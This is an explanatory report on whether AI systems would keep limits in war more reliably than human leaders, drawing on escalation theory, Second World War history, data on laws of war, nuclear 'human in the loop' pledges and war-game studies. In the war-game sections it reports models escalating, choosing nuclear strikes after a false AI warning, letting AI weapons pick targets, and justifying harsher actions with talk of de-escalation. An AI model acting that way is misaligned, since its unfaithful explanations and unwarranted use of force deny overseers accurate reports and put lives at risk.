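# Would AI decision-makers keep to limits in war more reliably than human leaders?

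## What are war limits, and what makes them hold?

By the middle of the Second World War, Britain and Germany each had large stocks of poison gas and the aircraft to deliver it. Neither used it against the other's soldiers or cities during the war. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas, but no higher authority could enforce the treaty, and the two countries were already bombing each other's cities heavily with other weapons.

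A war limit is a restriction on weapons, targets, territory or means that a warring side could break but observes, whether by treaty or by tacit understanding. A limited war is one in which at least one side holds back some of the means it has, usually because the other side does too. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) to analyse intelligence and draft plans, and may eventually let it direct force. Whether such systems would keep war limits more reliably than human leaders depends partly on the machines and partly on what makes a limit hold.

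### Thresholds and escalation

*Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a monograph by the American research organisation RAND for the US Air Force, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of conflict that crosses a threshold "considered significant by one or more of the participants". By this definition, a bombing raid twice as heavy as last week's may not be an escalation, while a single gas shell would be. Because the threshold need only matter to one participant, a side can escalate without knowing it by crossing a limit that matters only to the enemy. The word "threshold" is most useful for a line that both sides recognise as separating one level of war from the next. The standard example is the first use of nuclear weapons.

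In the 1960s the American strategist Herman Kahn described escalation as a ladder of forty-four rungs, from a crisis conducted mostly in words to an uncontrolled nuclear exchange. The ladder is still in use, with amendments. *Back to the Brink*, by the Hague think tank HCSS, treats each rung as a new threshold but adds sidesteps, in which a war spreads to new places or domains without growing more intense where it began.

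RAND distinguishes three ways of crossing a limit. Escalation is deliberate when a government knows where the line is and decides to cross it. It is inadvertent when the government acts intentionally but does not expect the enemy to see a crossing, as when a commander fires smoke shells and the other side takes them for gas. It is accidental when the action itself was a mistake, as when a crew loads the wrong shells or a bomber loses its way and hits a city. RAND recommends deterrence against deliberate escalation, clearer thresholds against inadvertent escalation, and tighter management of one's own forces against accidents. A machine could plausibly do better than people on one of these and worse on another, so it makes sense to compare them on each kind separately. People are not especially good at controlling escalation. In 2004 an Air Force war game escalated out of control, surprising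 both players and controllers, and it was one of several such episodes that led the service to commission RAND's study.

### Why enemies keep limits at all

During the Cold War, the economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic explanation of why enemies cooperate even while fighting. As Fujimoto and Benz (2026) restate it in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, war is a nonzero-sum game: one side's loss is not always the other's gain, so some outcomes are better for both. Enemies can bargain their way to those outcomes without talking, through what they do and refrain from doing. Schelling added that silent bargains need lines that stand out. Both sides can settle on "no gas" without negotiating, but "a little gas, in some places" would require them to agree on how much and where. Rivers, borders and the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons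 also stand out clearly enough to serve as limits.

The best-known statement of the underlying logic is James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which starts from the fact that fighting destroys things. Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 100. State A would win it outright with a probability of 70 per cent, and a war would cost A 10 and B 15. A can then expect 60 from fighting (70 minus 10) and B can expect 15 (30 minus 15). Any peaceful split that gives A between 60 and 85 leaves both at least as well off as a war would. The puzzle is why they would fight instead of agreeing on such a split. A's expected gain from the war does not explain it, since A would gain more from the same result without the costs.

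Fearon accepts two main explanations for war. The first is that each side has private information about its strength or resolve and a reason to misrepresent it. A state that admitted weakness would get a worse deal, so nobody can take its claims at face value, and the two sides may fail to find a split that both would have accepted. The second is a commitment problem, in which both sides would gain from an agreement but at least one would later have reason to break it. For instance, a rising state cannot bind itself not to exploit its future strength, so a declining neighbour may attack while it still can. Fearon finds a third explanation, that the prize cannot be divided, less convincing. Powell (2006) later argued that these cases are also commitment problems.

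The same argument applies to limits within a war. Gas warfare would have badly hurt both Britain and Germany and might have barely changed the balance between them, so something would have had to cause them to break the limit on gas, just as something has to cause a war. Each side might have doubted that the other could or would retaliate, or might have expected the other to use gas once it was losing.

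Fearon sets aside two further explanations for war, that leaders may be irrational and that they may enjoy its benefits while soldiers and citizens bear the burdens. He regards the second as very important in practice, but he is asking what rational states would do. A comparison between people and machines has to include both, because some of the hopes for AI restraint depend on removing these human failings.

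### When reciprocity is enough

When no court can enforce a limit, the warring sides usually enforce it themselves through reciprocity. Each side keeps the limit as long as the other does and answers a breach with a breach. The theory of repeated games gives a condition under which this works.

Suppose two enemies choose each month whether to keep a limit. A month of mutual restraint is worth r to a side, and a month of unlimited war is worth u. A side that breaks the limit gets r plus a one-off gain g that month, because the enemy has not yet responded. The enemy then breaks the limit too, and the side gets u every month after that. Each month counts d times as much as the one before, where d is between 0 and 1. A side has a low d if it is impatient or expects the war to end soon.

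Keeping the limit is worth r + dr + d²r and so on, which adds up to r/(1 − d). Breaking it is worth r + g + du/(1 − d). Keeping is at least as good as breaking when

g ≤ d(r − u)/(1 − d)

For the limit to hold, the gain from a breach must not exceed the value of all the future restraint it would forfeit. With r = 1, u = 0, g = 2 and d = 0.9, keeping the limit is worth 10 and breaking it is worth 3, so the limit holds even though a breach would triple the payoff in the month it happened.

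Small changes can make the limit fail. If d falls to 0.5, keeping the limit is worth 2 and breaking it is still worth 3. If d stays at 0.9 but the side is losing under the existing limits, so that a month of restraint is worth only 0.2 to it, keeping is worth 2 and breaking 2.2. HCSS observes that not losing becomes a goal in itself once a crisis has started, which would raise g and make breaking more attractive. The calculation also assumes that the war goes on after the breach; a side that could win outright by breaking the limit would never face the retaliation.

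Handing the decision to a machine does not by itself change what a gas attack or a nuclear strike would do to a country. It may change how much weight the decision-maker gives to later months, how well it estimates the other values in the condition, and how often mistakes happen. The condition leaves out mistakes because it assumes that each side sees every breach and never sees one that did not happen.

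### Reliability and a fair comparison

A limit that both sides want to keep can still fail by mistake. Suppose the numbers stay the same, but each month there is also a 5 per cent chance that an accident or a misreading sets off unlimited war, whatever the two governments intend. Keeping the limit is still worth about 6.9, well above 3, so neither side has a reason to break it. But the chance that it lasts two years is only about 29 per cent, or about 79 per cent if the monthly risk is 1 per cent. Reliability, the chance that a limit survives a given war including its accidents, setbacks and temptations, therefore depends on error rates as well as motives. It also depends on how enemies respond to errors. The calculation assumes that one breach ends restraint for good. If a side instead retaliates once and then returns to the limit, restraint can recover, but the deterrent is weaker.

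Showing that AI is more reliable than a human leader would require comparing the two under the same limit, with the same stakes and the same information. Comparing a president who had forty minutes and contradictory reports with a model that read a short, clear paragraph about two invented countries would prove little. The human in the comparison also has to be the leader a state would actually have had, with that leader's staff, rather than an ideal statesman.

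Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* that a pattern in a model's answers can be attributed to the model only if it persists through changes that should not matter, such as repeating the question or reordering the options. They gave eight large language models 151 expert-written scenarios, varying the framing and the state that the model advised. They posed each prompt five times with the options shuffled, collecting about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the models gave the same answer all five times on only 43 per cent of prompts. The share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 to 23 per cent across models.

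These were multiple-choice questions, and only models answered them, so the figures cannot show whether people would have done better. They do count against treating "AI" as one decision-maker with one temperament, and against drawing conclusions from a single run. The same caution applies to people, but nobody can rerun a crisis to find out whether a leader's restraint came from disposition or luck.

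The legal scholar Ashley Deeks warns that adversaries may forgive human error more readily than machine error. In her brief for *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (Erskine, 2025), a policy report from the Australian National University, she concludes that states should hesitate to deploy systems that are no more accurate than people. If she is right, a machine that erred as often as a general would still keep limits less reliably, because more of its errors would bring retaliation. This is a conjecture about how enemies would react, though, and a state might equally accept "the software failed" as a reason not to retaliate.

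### How much authority AI has

The answer depends heavily on what the machine is allowed to do. An AI adviser recommends and a person decides. An AI delegate acts within bounds that people have set, for example by firing at incoming missiles without asking each time. An AI commander would set the bounds itself and decide whether to keep observing a limit. Military writers more often speak of a human "in the loop", who must select and authorise each target, or "on the loop", who can stop an automated action but does not have to approve it. Those terms describe single engagements and leave open who decides which targets or weapons are off limits for the war as a whole.

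Today's military AI systems mostly advise people, and no government has announced anything like an AI commander. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) report that the Pentagon is concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and that it used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in Iran. They say nuclear operations are a lower priority, though some work continues, such as cybersecurity for nuclear command systems. Militaries can delegate more at lower levels of command, where Fujimoto and Benz describe commercial software that assigns tasks to drones automatically.

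Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states as having said in some form that humans will control decisions on nuclear use: the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan. The count excludes Israel and North Korea. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* shows that the wording varies a good deal. In May 2026 the United States promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for both informing and executing a president's decision. Russia speaks of human judgment playing a decisive role, and it opposes putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not define them. India repeated its position in a United Nations disarmament debate on 19 October 2026, where its delegate said that humans should take the decision to use nuclear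 weapons, according to News India Times in *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

The newest statement covers more than nuclear weapons but is the least formal. On 20 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the talks includes the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The declaration that the two presidents signed with Vladimir Putin the day before does not mention AI either, as the Greek outlet Newsbomb noted in *«Ένας πυρηνικός πόλεμος δεν πρέπει να διεξαχθεί»* (2026), although the three leaders promised talks on reducing nuclear risks.

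None of these promises comes with agreed definitions or a means of enforcement. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, points out that states have yet to define which actions must remain under human oversight. In a UN General Assembly vote, the major nuclear-armed states opposed a resolution asking governments to adopt and publish policies that would put the principle into practice. The Indian think tank ORF believes they did so to avoid commitments that might constrain them later.

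The pledges also barely cover AI advisers, which can have more power than their title suggests. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions stay with humans, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* states that human control would require, at a minimum, that leaders know when an assessment came from an AI system, be able to challenge its assumptions and stated confidence, and have the authority and time to disregard it.

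## How well have human leaders kept to limits?

Those who promise to keep humans in control of force assume that people are a good safeguard, but the record is mixed. Between the world wars, governments singled out three ways of fighting as especially inhumane: submarine attacks on merchant and passenger ships, the bombing of civilians, and poison gas. Britain and Germany both wanted limits on all three when they went to war in September 1939. The limits on submarines and bombing collapsed within about a year, while the limit on gas held until the end of the war.

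Legro's *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (1994) compares the three limits. Accidents strained each limit, and Legro asks why some accidents ended restraint while both sides disregarded others.

### Three limits in the Second World War

International rules, which Britain and Germany reaffirmed in 1936, forbade submarines to sink merchant or passenger ships without first providing for the safety of the people on board. Hitler ordered his submarines to obey the rules, because unrestricted attacks in the First World War had helped bring the United States in against Germany. On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, the submarine captain Joseph Lemp torpedoed the British liner *Athenia*, and 112 people died. Lemp claimed he had taken it for an armed cruiser, zigzagging without lights. The ship had its lights on and was not zigzagging, and the evening was clear.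 Hitler and the head of his navy did not believe that a German submarine was responsible, but Karl Dönitz, who had trained the crews, thought it quite possible.

Britain treated the sinking of the *Athenia* as deliberate and took countermeasures, which German submariners then cited in asking for looser rules. By October Germany was attacking British merchant ships largely without restriction. A week after the *Athenia* sank, HMS *Triton* torpedoed another British submarine by mistake. In December HMS *Salmon* had the German liner *Bremen* within range. The submarine surfaced and ordered the liner to stop, as the rules for merchant ships required, but a German aircraft drove it off. The *Bremen* was carrying troops, so the *Salmon* could lawfully have sunk it. Legro attributes the difference between the two navies' conduct to training. Dönitz had prepared his crews to attack trade, while the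 Royal Navy thought of submarines mainly as scouts and as weapons against warships.

No treaty covered bombing, but Britain and Germany agreed at the start of the Second World War not to bomb undefended civilians. In May 1940 British bombers raided the German town of Mönchengladbach, possibly by accident. On 15 May, the day after German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam, the British government approved a wider offensive against Germany. Historians dispute whether Rotterdam was a defended city and therefore a permitted target. Germany did not retaliate against British cities. Hitler reportedly assumed that someone on the British side had acted rashly or that the Royal Air Force had acted on its own.

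Both sides were still sparing each other's capitals on the night of 24 August, when twelve German bombers overshot factories and refineries east of London and bombed the city. They did light damage and killed four people. Hitler was furious and had the crews sent to the infantry. Churchill sent about 100 bombers to Berlin the next day, and the reprisals that followed ended what was left of the limit. Churchill had good reason to suspect a mistake, because the German raid was so small. But he had shown interest in bombing Berlin since July, with 1 September as a planning date. The political scientist George Quester has suggested that Churchill hoped to draw German attacks away from the RAF's fighters and onto London, but Legro finds little direct evidence for this.

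The limit on gas survived worse accidents. In 1939 Polish troops defending a bridge used mustard gas, which killed and injured several German soldiers. German commanders assumed, correctly, that the Polish high command had not ordered it, and the army's chief of staff stopped the foreign ministry from using the incident as propaganda. In 1941 German units made five reports of Soviet gas attacks, and twelve soldiers had mustard burns. Their superiors concluded that perhaps one gas bomb had fallen.

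In December 1943 German bombs hit an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs in the Italian port of Bari. About 1,000 civilians died, as well as soldiers, many of them from the gas. The Allies censored the news and, once they could no longer hide the accident, announced that their policy was still not to use gas first. At Anzio in 1944 a German shell burst open an Allied gas store, and the gas drifted towards the German lines. The Allied commander told his German counterpart that it was an accident, and he was believed.

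### Culture, retaliation or norms

Legro's explanation is military culture, meaning an armed service's beliefs about the right way to fight. These beliefs shape what the service trains for, what equipment it buys, which reports it believes and which options it can offer a leader in a crisis. The RAF had built itself around the idea that bombing would break an enemy's will. Its first long-serving chief, Hugh Trenchard, rated the effect on morale at twenty times the physical damage. Churchill had doubted this before the war, but by July 1940 he was calling for an "absolutely devastating, exterminating attack" by heavy bombers. The German air force, by contrast, had prepared mainly to support armies in the field. Neither country's army liked gas, which slowed movement, strained supply lines and brought civilian chemists into military affairs. The RAF's enthusiasm for bombing also helped to preserve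 the limit on gas, because in 1944 the British chiefs of staff did not want gas to displace high explosive and incendiaries in their bombers.

By Legro's own count, culture correctly predicts all seven of the outcomes he examines. The three rival explanations each predict three at most. They are the confusion of battle, the fear of being struck first, and the idea that all military organisations push for escalation. But the sample is small, with seven outcomes from two countries in one war, and Legro knew the results when he scored the theories.

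Fear of retaliation is the most obvious alternative explanation. It explains the gas limit well, since each side could have drenched the other's cities with gas. Legro objects that gas worked best as a surprise, so fear should have pushed both sides to strike first. He also points to Japan's use of gas in China. In 1942 British commanders played it down because India was vulnerable to gas attack, but in 1944, when India was no longer at risk, they still refused to accept the evidence. But Japan's attacks also support the retaliation theory, because China had no chemical weapons with which to reply. Retaliation explains why neither Britain nor Germany started a gas war on purpose, though culture may explain why they forgave accidents.

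The other main rival explanation is the strength of norms. Legal status does not explain the difference, because the submarine rules and the gas ban were both international law and only the gas ban lasted. People may have found gas more repugnant than torpedoes, but to use that as an explanation, we would have to measure the repugnance separately from whether the ban lasted. In his book *Cooperation under Fire* (1995), Legro argues that military culture shaped what governments wanted more than norms or the balance of power did.

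### The record across a century

The fullest evidence across many wars comes from Morrow (2009), *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, a draft of the book he later published as *Order within Anarchy*. Morrow covers wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. He splits each war into pairs of enemies and records how each state treated the other on nine issues. For example, France's treatment of German prisoners in the First World War and Germany's treatment of French prisoners are separate cases. His team rated how serious and how frequent the violations were. They left declarations of war out of the main analysis because each side can break that rule only once.

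Of the 947 cases with usable evidence, 41 per cent had no recorded violations. In another 32 per cent, violations were minor, or major but infrequent. Major violations were common in 21 per cent, and in 6 per cent the state more or less ignored the rule. The results differ greatly by issue. The table, calculated from Morrow's counts, shows how often neither side in a pair had a recorded violation.

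| Issue | Warring pairs | Pairs with no violation by either side | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | 102 | 79 | 77% |
| Truces and ceasefires | 34 | 13 | 38% |
| Aerial bombing | 80 | 20 | 25% |
| Conduct at sea | 50 | 12 | 24% |
| Prisoners of war | 85 | 6 | 7% |
| Cultural property | 33 | 1 | 3% |
| Treatment of the wounded | 59 | 2 | 3% |
| Treatment of civilians | 90 | 2 | 2% |

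The method somewhat exaggerates the gap, because where Morrow knew nothing about one side's conduct, he assumed a few violations against civilians, prisoners, the wounded and cultural property, and none at sea or with gas. His explanation for the pattern is still persuasive. A soldier cannot use gas unless a commander issues it, but any armed soldier can shoot a prisoner. Rules that individuals can break on their own are broken regularly, and the enemy cannot easily tell whether anyone ordered the violations.

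Software under central control might not loot or shoot prisoners on its own initiative, which is a promising advantage over human soldiers. But leaders were responsible for most of the worst conduct. Of the 61 cases in which a state ignored a rule, Morrow attributes 57 to state policy and only 4 to individuals.

The two sides had the same level of compliance in just over half of the pairs and differed by more than one level in only about 7 per cent. Morrow estimates that after one side's first violation, the other had a five-in-six chance of committing one within five days. He cannot show that every such violation was deliberate retaliation, but the timing suggests that many were.

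First violations tended to come early. Morrow puts the chance that a side has broken a given rule at about 15 per cent after a month of war, over 30 per cent after six months and over half after two years. The daily risk of a first violation falls to less than half its initial level within a month. A limit that survives the opening weeks therefore has a better chance of lasting, and a decision-maker who needed a period of adjustment would be least reliable when violations are most likely.

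### Do treaties help?

After allowing for differences between issues, Morrow finds that each side's conduct depends more strongly on the other's when both have ratified the relevant treaty. Depending on the comparison, this dependence ranges from roughly a quarter stronger to more than two and a half times as strong. Joint ratification also makes full compliance somewhat more likely. The unadjusted difference is small, with states keeping a rule fully in 42 per cent of cases where both sides had ratified and in 39 per cent of the others. Morrow argues that these figures hide the effect of treaties because the issues differ so much and no state has ever ratified a treaty on aerial bombing.

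Democracies behaved better on rules they had ratified. On rules they had not ratified, they had the worst record of any group, including non-democracies. Aerial bombing accounts for about a third of the difference, since democracies carried out most of the century's large bombing campaigns. Ratification made little difference to how other governments behaved unless the enemy had also ratified. Morrow reads this as evidence that democracies' good behaviour depended on specific legal commitments rather than general moral restraint.

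Valentino, Huth and Croco (2006), in *Covenants Without the Sword*, looked only at the deliberate killing of civilians in wars between states from 1900 to 2003. They found no evidence that states bound by the Hague or Geneva Conventions killed fewer civilians than other states. The result held for democracies and for wars in which both sides had signed. This partly fits Morrow's findings, because protection failed most often for civilians in his data too. But the two studies do disagree, because Morrow finds that joint ratification helped most on the rules that individual soldiers can easily break, and he includes the treatment of civilians among them.

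Even where treaties and good conduct go together, the treaty may not be the cause, because states may ratify only the rules they already mean to keep. Morrow accepts much of this. In *Gaming the Laws of War*, a review of Morrow's book, Chilton explains Morrow's theory that ratification matters because it reveals a state's preferences to its enemies, not because it changes those preferences. Chilton's example is Germany in the Second World War, which had ratified the rules on prisoners but kept to them with Western prisoners and not with Soviet ones. About 4 per cent of its Western prisoners died in its camps, against 57 per cent of its Soviet prisoners. The Soviet Union had not ratified, which fits the theory, but Germany was also fighting a war of racial conquest in the east.

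### Which failings might a machine lack?

Some limits fail by accident. Better navigation would probably have kept the twelve bombers away from London, and machines do not get tired or frightened, though they make mistakes of their own. Fewer accidents would help, but in Legro's cases it mattered more how leaders responded to them. Restraint on gas survived the disaster at Bari, while the limit on bombing ended after four deaths in London. A machine would need to judge the enemy's mistakes well, in addition to avoiding its own.

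Military organisations cause other failures, and an AI would probably repeat many of them. An AI adviser to Churchill would have relied on RAF intelligence, which overstated the effect of bombing on German morale, and would have chosen among plans that the RAF had prepared. It might have read that intelligence more sceptically, because it would have had no career or budget to protect. Lemp's crew, however, had practised attacking and received instructions about restraint only on the eve of war, and an AI trained mainly to win and then told to hold back might fail in a similar way.

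The record gives only limited support to the common view that the greatest danger is a desperate, losing side breaking every rule to save itself. Morrow found just nine cases in which a serious first violation came after at least a year of war. In one, Serbia was clearly losing when it forced about 40,000 Austro-Hungarian prisoners on a winter march through the Albanian mountains as its army retreated. In another, Iraq turned to gas in 1983 while Iran was gaining ground. Germany did not use gas even as it collapsed in 1945, and its armed forces gave priority to moving the stocks out of the way so that no accident would provoke the Allies. A machine would not fear its own trial or execution, which would remove one motive for a last gamble, but the danger to the state it served would still be a motive.

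Revenge is the human failing a machine seems most likely to lack. On 15 August 1945, after hearing the emperor announce Japan's surrender, a group of Japanese officers at Fukuoka beheaded seventeen captured American airmen. The killings could no longer affect the war. A machine would not have acted out of anger unless it had learned to imitate human anger. But retaliation also enforces many limits, and a system that never responded to breaches might invite more of them. In Morrow's data, total compliance was worst when only one side had ratified the relevant treaty, and he concludes from this that one-sided restraint is not a good thing.

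Many violations happen because a government judges that it will gain from breaking the rule, not because of any of these failings. Morrow examined seventeen cases in which a state broke a rule early and seriously although his model predicted that it would not. In eleven, the violator stood to gain even if the victim retaliated. Italy bombed Ethiopian civilians in 1935, for instance, when Ethiopia had too few aircraft to respond. Replacing an angry or frightened leader with a machine would not remove that incentive, and the machine might be better at detecting it. Leaders can also have their own political reasons to escalate.

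### What the record cannot show

Keeping to a limit leaves little evidence, so historians can rarely date a decision not to use gas, though they can often date a gas attack. When both sides keep a rule, Morrow cannot tell whether they did so out of fear of retaliation or self-restraint. People who commit atrocities also tend to hide them, so actual conduct was probably worse than the record shows.

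The data also stop in 1991 and cover wars between states, but Chilton notes that wars within states have become the more common kind. Nearly every state has now ratified the Geneva Conventions, so an enemy can no longer learn much from ratification. More recent evidence is discouraging. Hathaway (2024), in *War Unbound*, describes a breakdown of international law in Gaza and Ukraine. She writes that Hamas killed close to 1,200 people in Israel, and that by March 2024 Israel's subsequent campaign in Gaza had killed more than 30,000, an estimated two-thirds of them women and children.

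No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Nagasaki on 9 August 1945. This is human leaders' most important success in keeping to limits, but also the hardest to interpret. Nuclear-armed states have held back even in wars they failed to win against enemies without nuclear weapons, as the United States did in Vietnam and the Soviet Union did in Afghanistan. Fear of nuclear retaliation from those enemies cannot explain this restraint, and some scholars credit a nuclear taboo.

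Eighty-one years without nuclear use do not show that the risk was tiny. If the chance of use had been 1 per cent every year, the probability of 81 years without use would still have been about 44 per cent. If the chance had been 0.1 per cent, the probability would have been about 92 per cent. The human record is consistent with either figure, so nobody knows within a factor of ten how reliable a machine would have to be to do better.

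## Do AI models show more restraint than people in the same war game?

Researchers can compare people with AI models by giving both the same invented crisis, but few have done so. The most recent comparison uses models from early 2026, and nobody appears to have published one with newer models. Games in which models play only one another, such as those in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), provide no comparison with people.

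Existing comparisons do not show that models are more restrained than people. The models were more cautious than people on some choices and more aggressive on others, sometimes depending on their instructions.

### Why human players hold back

*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (Emery 2021) describes two rival games that RAND staff built in the mid-1950s, both called the "Cold War Game". In the mathematicians' version, a few players jointly ran nineteen countries and could see each other's boards. A table set the damage from hydrogen bombs. If the attacker was undamaged and the target had not been attacked the year before, a strike destroyed half the target's capital and 30 per cent of its population. One designer, Olaf Helmer, thought of the player as "something like an analogue computer". In one game, the United States and the Soviet Union opened with hydrogen bombs, and the player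 representing the Middle East then occupied both countries. The final round also ended in atomic war.

RAND's social scientists thought this absurdly unrealistic. They played their own version four times in 1955 and 1956. Specialists on each region played its governments and sent their moves secretly to referees. A committee called "Nature" added famines, deaths of important people and other events outside any government's control. Three senior diplomats joined the last game, which took a month. Nobody used a nuclear weapon in any of the four games. W.P. Davison, a RAND social scientist, wrote that players felt a "sense of crushing responsibility", and that people who had called for bold policies in print became as cautious as the leaders they had criticised.

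Emery concludes that realism engaged the players' emotions and, through them, their moral judgement. The evidence is thin, because the two games also differed in players, rules and purpose. Emery admits that the players in the mathematicians' game may not have taken it seriously, or may have been testing its boundaries.

The mathematicians had asked players to behave like machines, but people made the decisions in both of the games that Emery compares. Some later writers have nevertheless treated this episode as a test of machines. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), for example, cites Emery for the claim that replacing human players with computer models made play more "rational" but also more likely to turn nuclear. RAND did later build machine-controlled players, which *New Methods for Strategic Analysis* (Levin and Builder, 1982) recommends because they make the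 reasons for their moves explicit and reproducible.

A larger set of games suggests another explanation for human restraint. The political scientist Reid Pauly, whose work Emery discusses, studied 26 games played between 1958 and 1972 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which had adopted the social scientists' format. Players used nuclear weapons in two games, when American troops faced serious defeat. Those who held back mostly cited deterrence, practicality and reputation, and rarely said that nuclear weapons were immoral.

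If Emery is right, a machine that feels no dread may lack what restrained the players, although it has learned from a great deal of writing by people who felt it. If Pauly's players gave their real reasons, a machine could weigh the same ones. Emery doubts that those were their only reasons, because he thinks the professional language of nuclear strategy discouraged people from talking about morality.

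### Student teams and models from 2026

The most recent comparison deserves the most weight, though it has serious flaws. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) used four exercises that students at American universities had played. They covered the Middle East, the Arctic, a wildfire in the United States, and US-Chinese tension over trade and Taiwan. Each group represented a government or organisation, and in each round it chose one economic, one security and one political action from menus of three to six options, which instructors had graded by severity. The researchers gave the same briefings and menus to six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.

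In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students between 25 per cent (Grok) and 54 per cent (Gemini) of the time. In the second round, they did so only 16 to 33 per cent of the time, about as often as they would have by picking at random from three to six options (17 to 33 per cent).

The students and all six models chose more severe actions in the second round. Mistral escalated most sharply and Qwen least, with the students in between. The study therefore gives no evidence that models as a group are more restrained than the students. It also suggests that the models' explanations are a poor guide to their behavior, since about a third appealed mainly to stability and de-escalation even as the actions they justified became harsher.

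The students and the models did not play quite the same game, however. The students discussed the results of the first round before choosing again. Under the published prompt, a model chooses for every government in both rounds in a single reply, so the models seem to have made their second-round choices without learning how the first had turned out. That could by itself explain why agreement fell. The options were also mostly short of war, such as sanctions, surveillance and military exercises, so the study measures how hard a government pushes in a crisis and provides little evidence of whether it would keep to a limit once fighting had started.

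### Experts and older models over Taiwan

Lamparth and colleagues' study has better human players but much older models. They recruited 214 people with backgrounds in the armed forces, intelligence, government and academia, divided them into 48 teams, and compared these with teams simulated by OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. An earlier version of the study had 107 experts in 21 teams and only the first two models, so its figures differ.

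The scenario, set in 2026, placed an American aircraft carrier and its escorts near the Taiwan Strait, facing many small Chinese militia vessels. Each team advised the president, whose priorities were, in order, to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalating the crisis. In the first move, the teams recommended when to open fire and how to use a new AI-enabled weapon. Whatever they recommended, the president let the weapon fire automatically, and it misfired and caused Chinese casualties. In the second move, the teams planned what to do next, facing a China that wanted either to escalate or to preserve the status quo.

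GPT-3.5 showed no statistically significant difference from the experts in how often it chose 16 of the 21 possible actions across the two moves. The figure was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the newer models resembled the experts less. All three models recommended "hold fire unless fired upon" more often than the experts did, which is some evidence of machine restraint. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o also chose more often to let the AI weapon select targets, and in the second move all three models more often chose to increase defence production.

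A limit has to hold even after an accident like the misfire. The table shows how likely each kind of team was to act aggressively in the second move, depending on what it had done in the first.

| Players | After an aggressive first move | After a de-escalatory first move |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 86% |

Expert teams that started cautiously were the most likely to avoid aggression after the accident. The human estimate of 65 per cent has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, so the gap with GPT-4 could easily be due to chance. The gaps with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are less likely to be due to chance.

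The models' choices changed with their instructions. When the researchers included the president's priorities in the briefing, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire at the Chinese vessels, although one of the priorities was to avoid escalation. GPT-4 and GPT-4o did not fire more often, but they became less likely to recommend holding fire until attacked. In Carnegie Council's *Risking Escalation for the Sake of Efficiency* (2024), Lamparth describes one model opening fire after it was instructed to avoid friendly casualties. All the human teams received the priorities, so the study cannot show whether the priorities affected people's choices in the same way.

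Asking a model to write out a discussion among the team's members before deciding also made its choices more aggressive. This brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts, which implies that they were less aggressive than people when they answered directly. It made GPT-4o more aggressive than the experts. GPT-4 could therefore appear either more restrained than people or about as restrained, depending on whether it wrote out a discussion first.

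Changing the descriptions of the simulated players had no detectable effect on their choices. Teams of "strict pacifists" chose much the same actions as teams of "aggressive sociopaths". The simulated advisers also rarely disagreed with one another, whereas real advisers do, and a leader may depend on that disagreement.

The researchers told the models to imitate a human team accurately, so when a model's choices differed from the experts', it may only have imitated them badly. It might have given different advice if a president had asked for it directly.

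### Trusting a warning system over the evidence

Another experiment, from an undergraduate thesis, asked people and models to decide directly whether to use nuclear weapons. It recreated the problem that faced the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov in 1983, when he judged a warning of an American missile attack to be false. The study is small and old, with 113 people and 60 runs of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

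Participants read about five crises between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 early-warning indicators. They had 105 seconds per crisis to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched. In the fifth, the indicators did not suggest a high risk, but some participants also saw an AI system's estimate of a 67 per cent chance of attack and its recommendation to strike pre-emptively.

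In the last crisis, 8.8 per cent of people with no AI system launched a nuclear strike, compared with 31.4 per cent of those whose AI system had been reliable in the first four crises. The figure fell to 9.1 per cent when people had seen the system make one bad mistake earlier. GPT-3.5 never launched without the AI warning, but launched in nine of ten runs after a reliable system had advised it to. GPT-4 also never launched without the warning, but launched in four of ten runs after a reliable system's advice.

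The models never launched without the warning, but this is weak evidence that they show more restraint than people. A model that launched as often as people did would still have about a 40 per cent chance of getting through ten runs without a launch. With the false warning, GPT-4 launched in four of ten runs, which is also compatible with the human rate of 31.4 per cent. Only GPT-3.5 was clearly worse than people at resisting the warning.

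About two-thirds of the human participants said they had no significant relevant expertise. The experiment had no group that received the same advice from a person, so it cannot show that people trust a machine more than they would trust a colleague. Its results do count against the assumption that an AI decision-maker would naturally be more sceptical of another machine's warning.

### Restraint in a game and restraint in office

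War games may make people look less restrained than they would be in office. Nobody dies in a game, and a player can start a nuclear war out of boredom or curiosity. No leader has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, but the MIT players used them in two of 26 games. Part of this difference may arise because game designers often write scenarios that leave players few good options.

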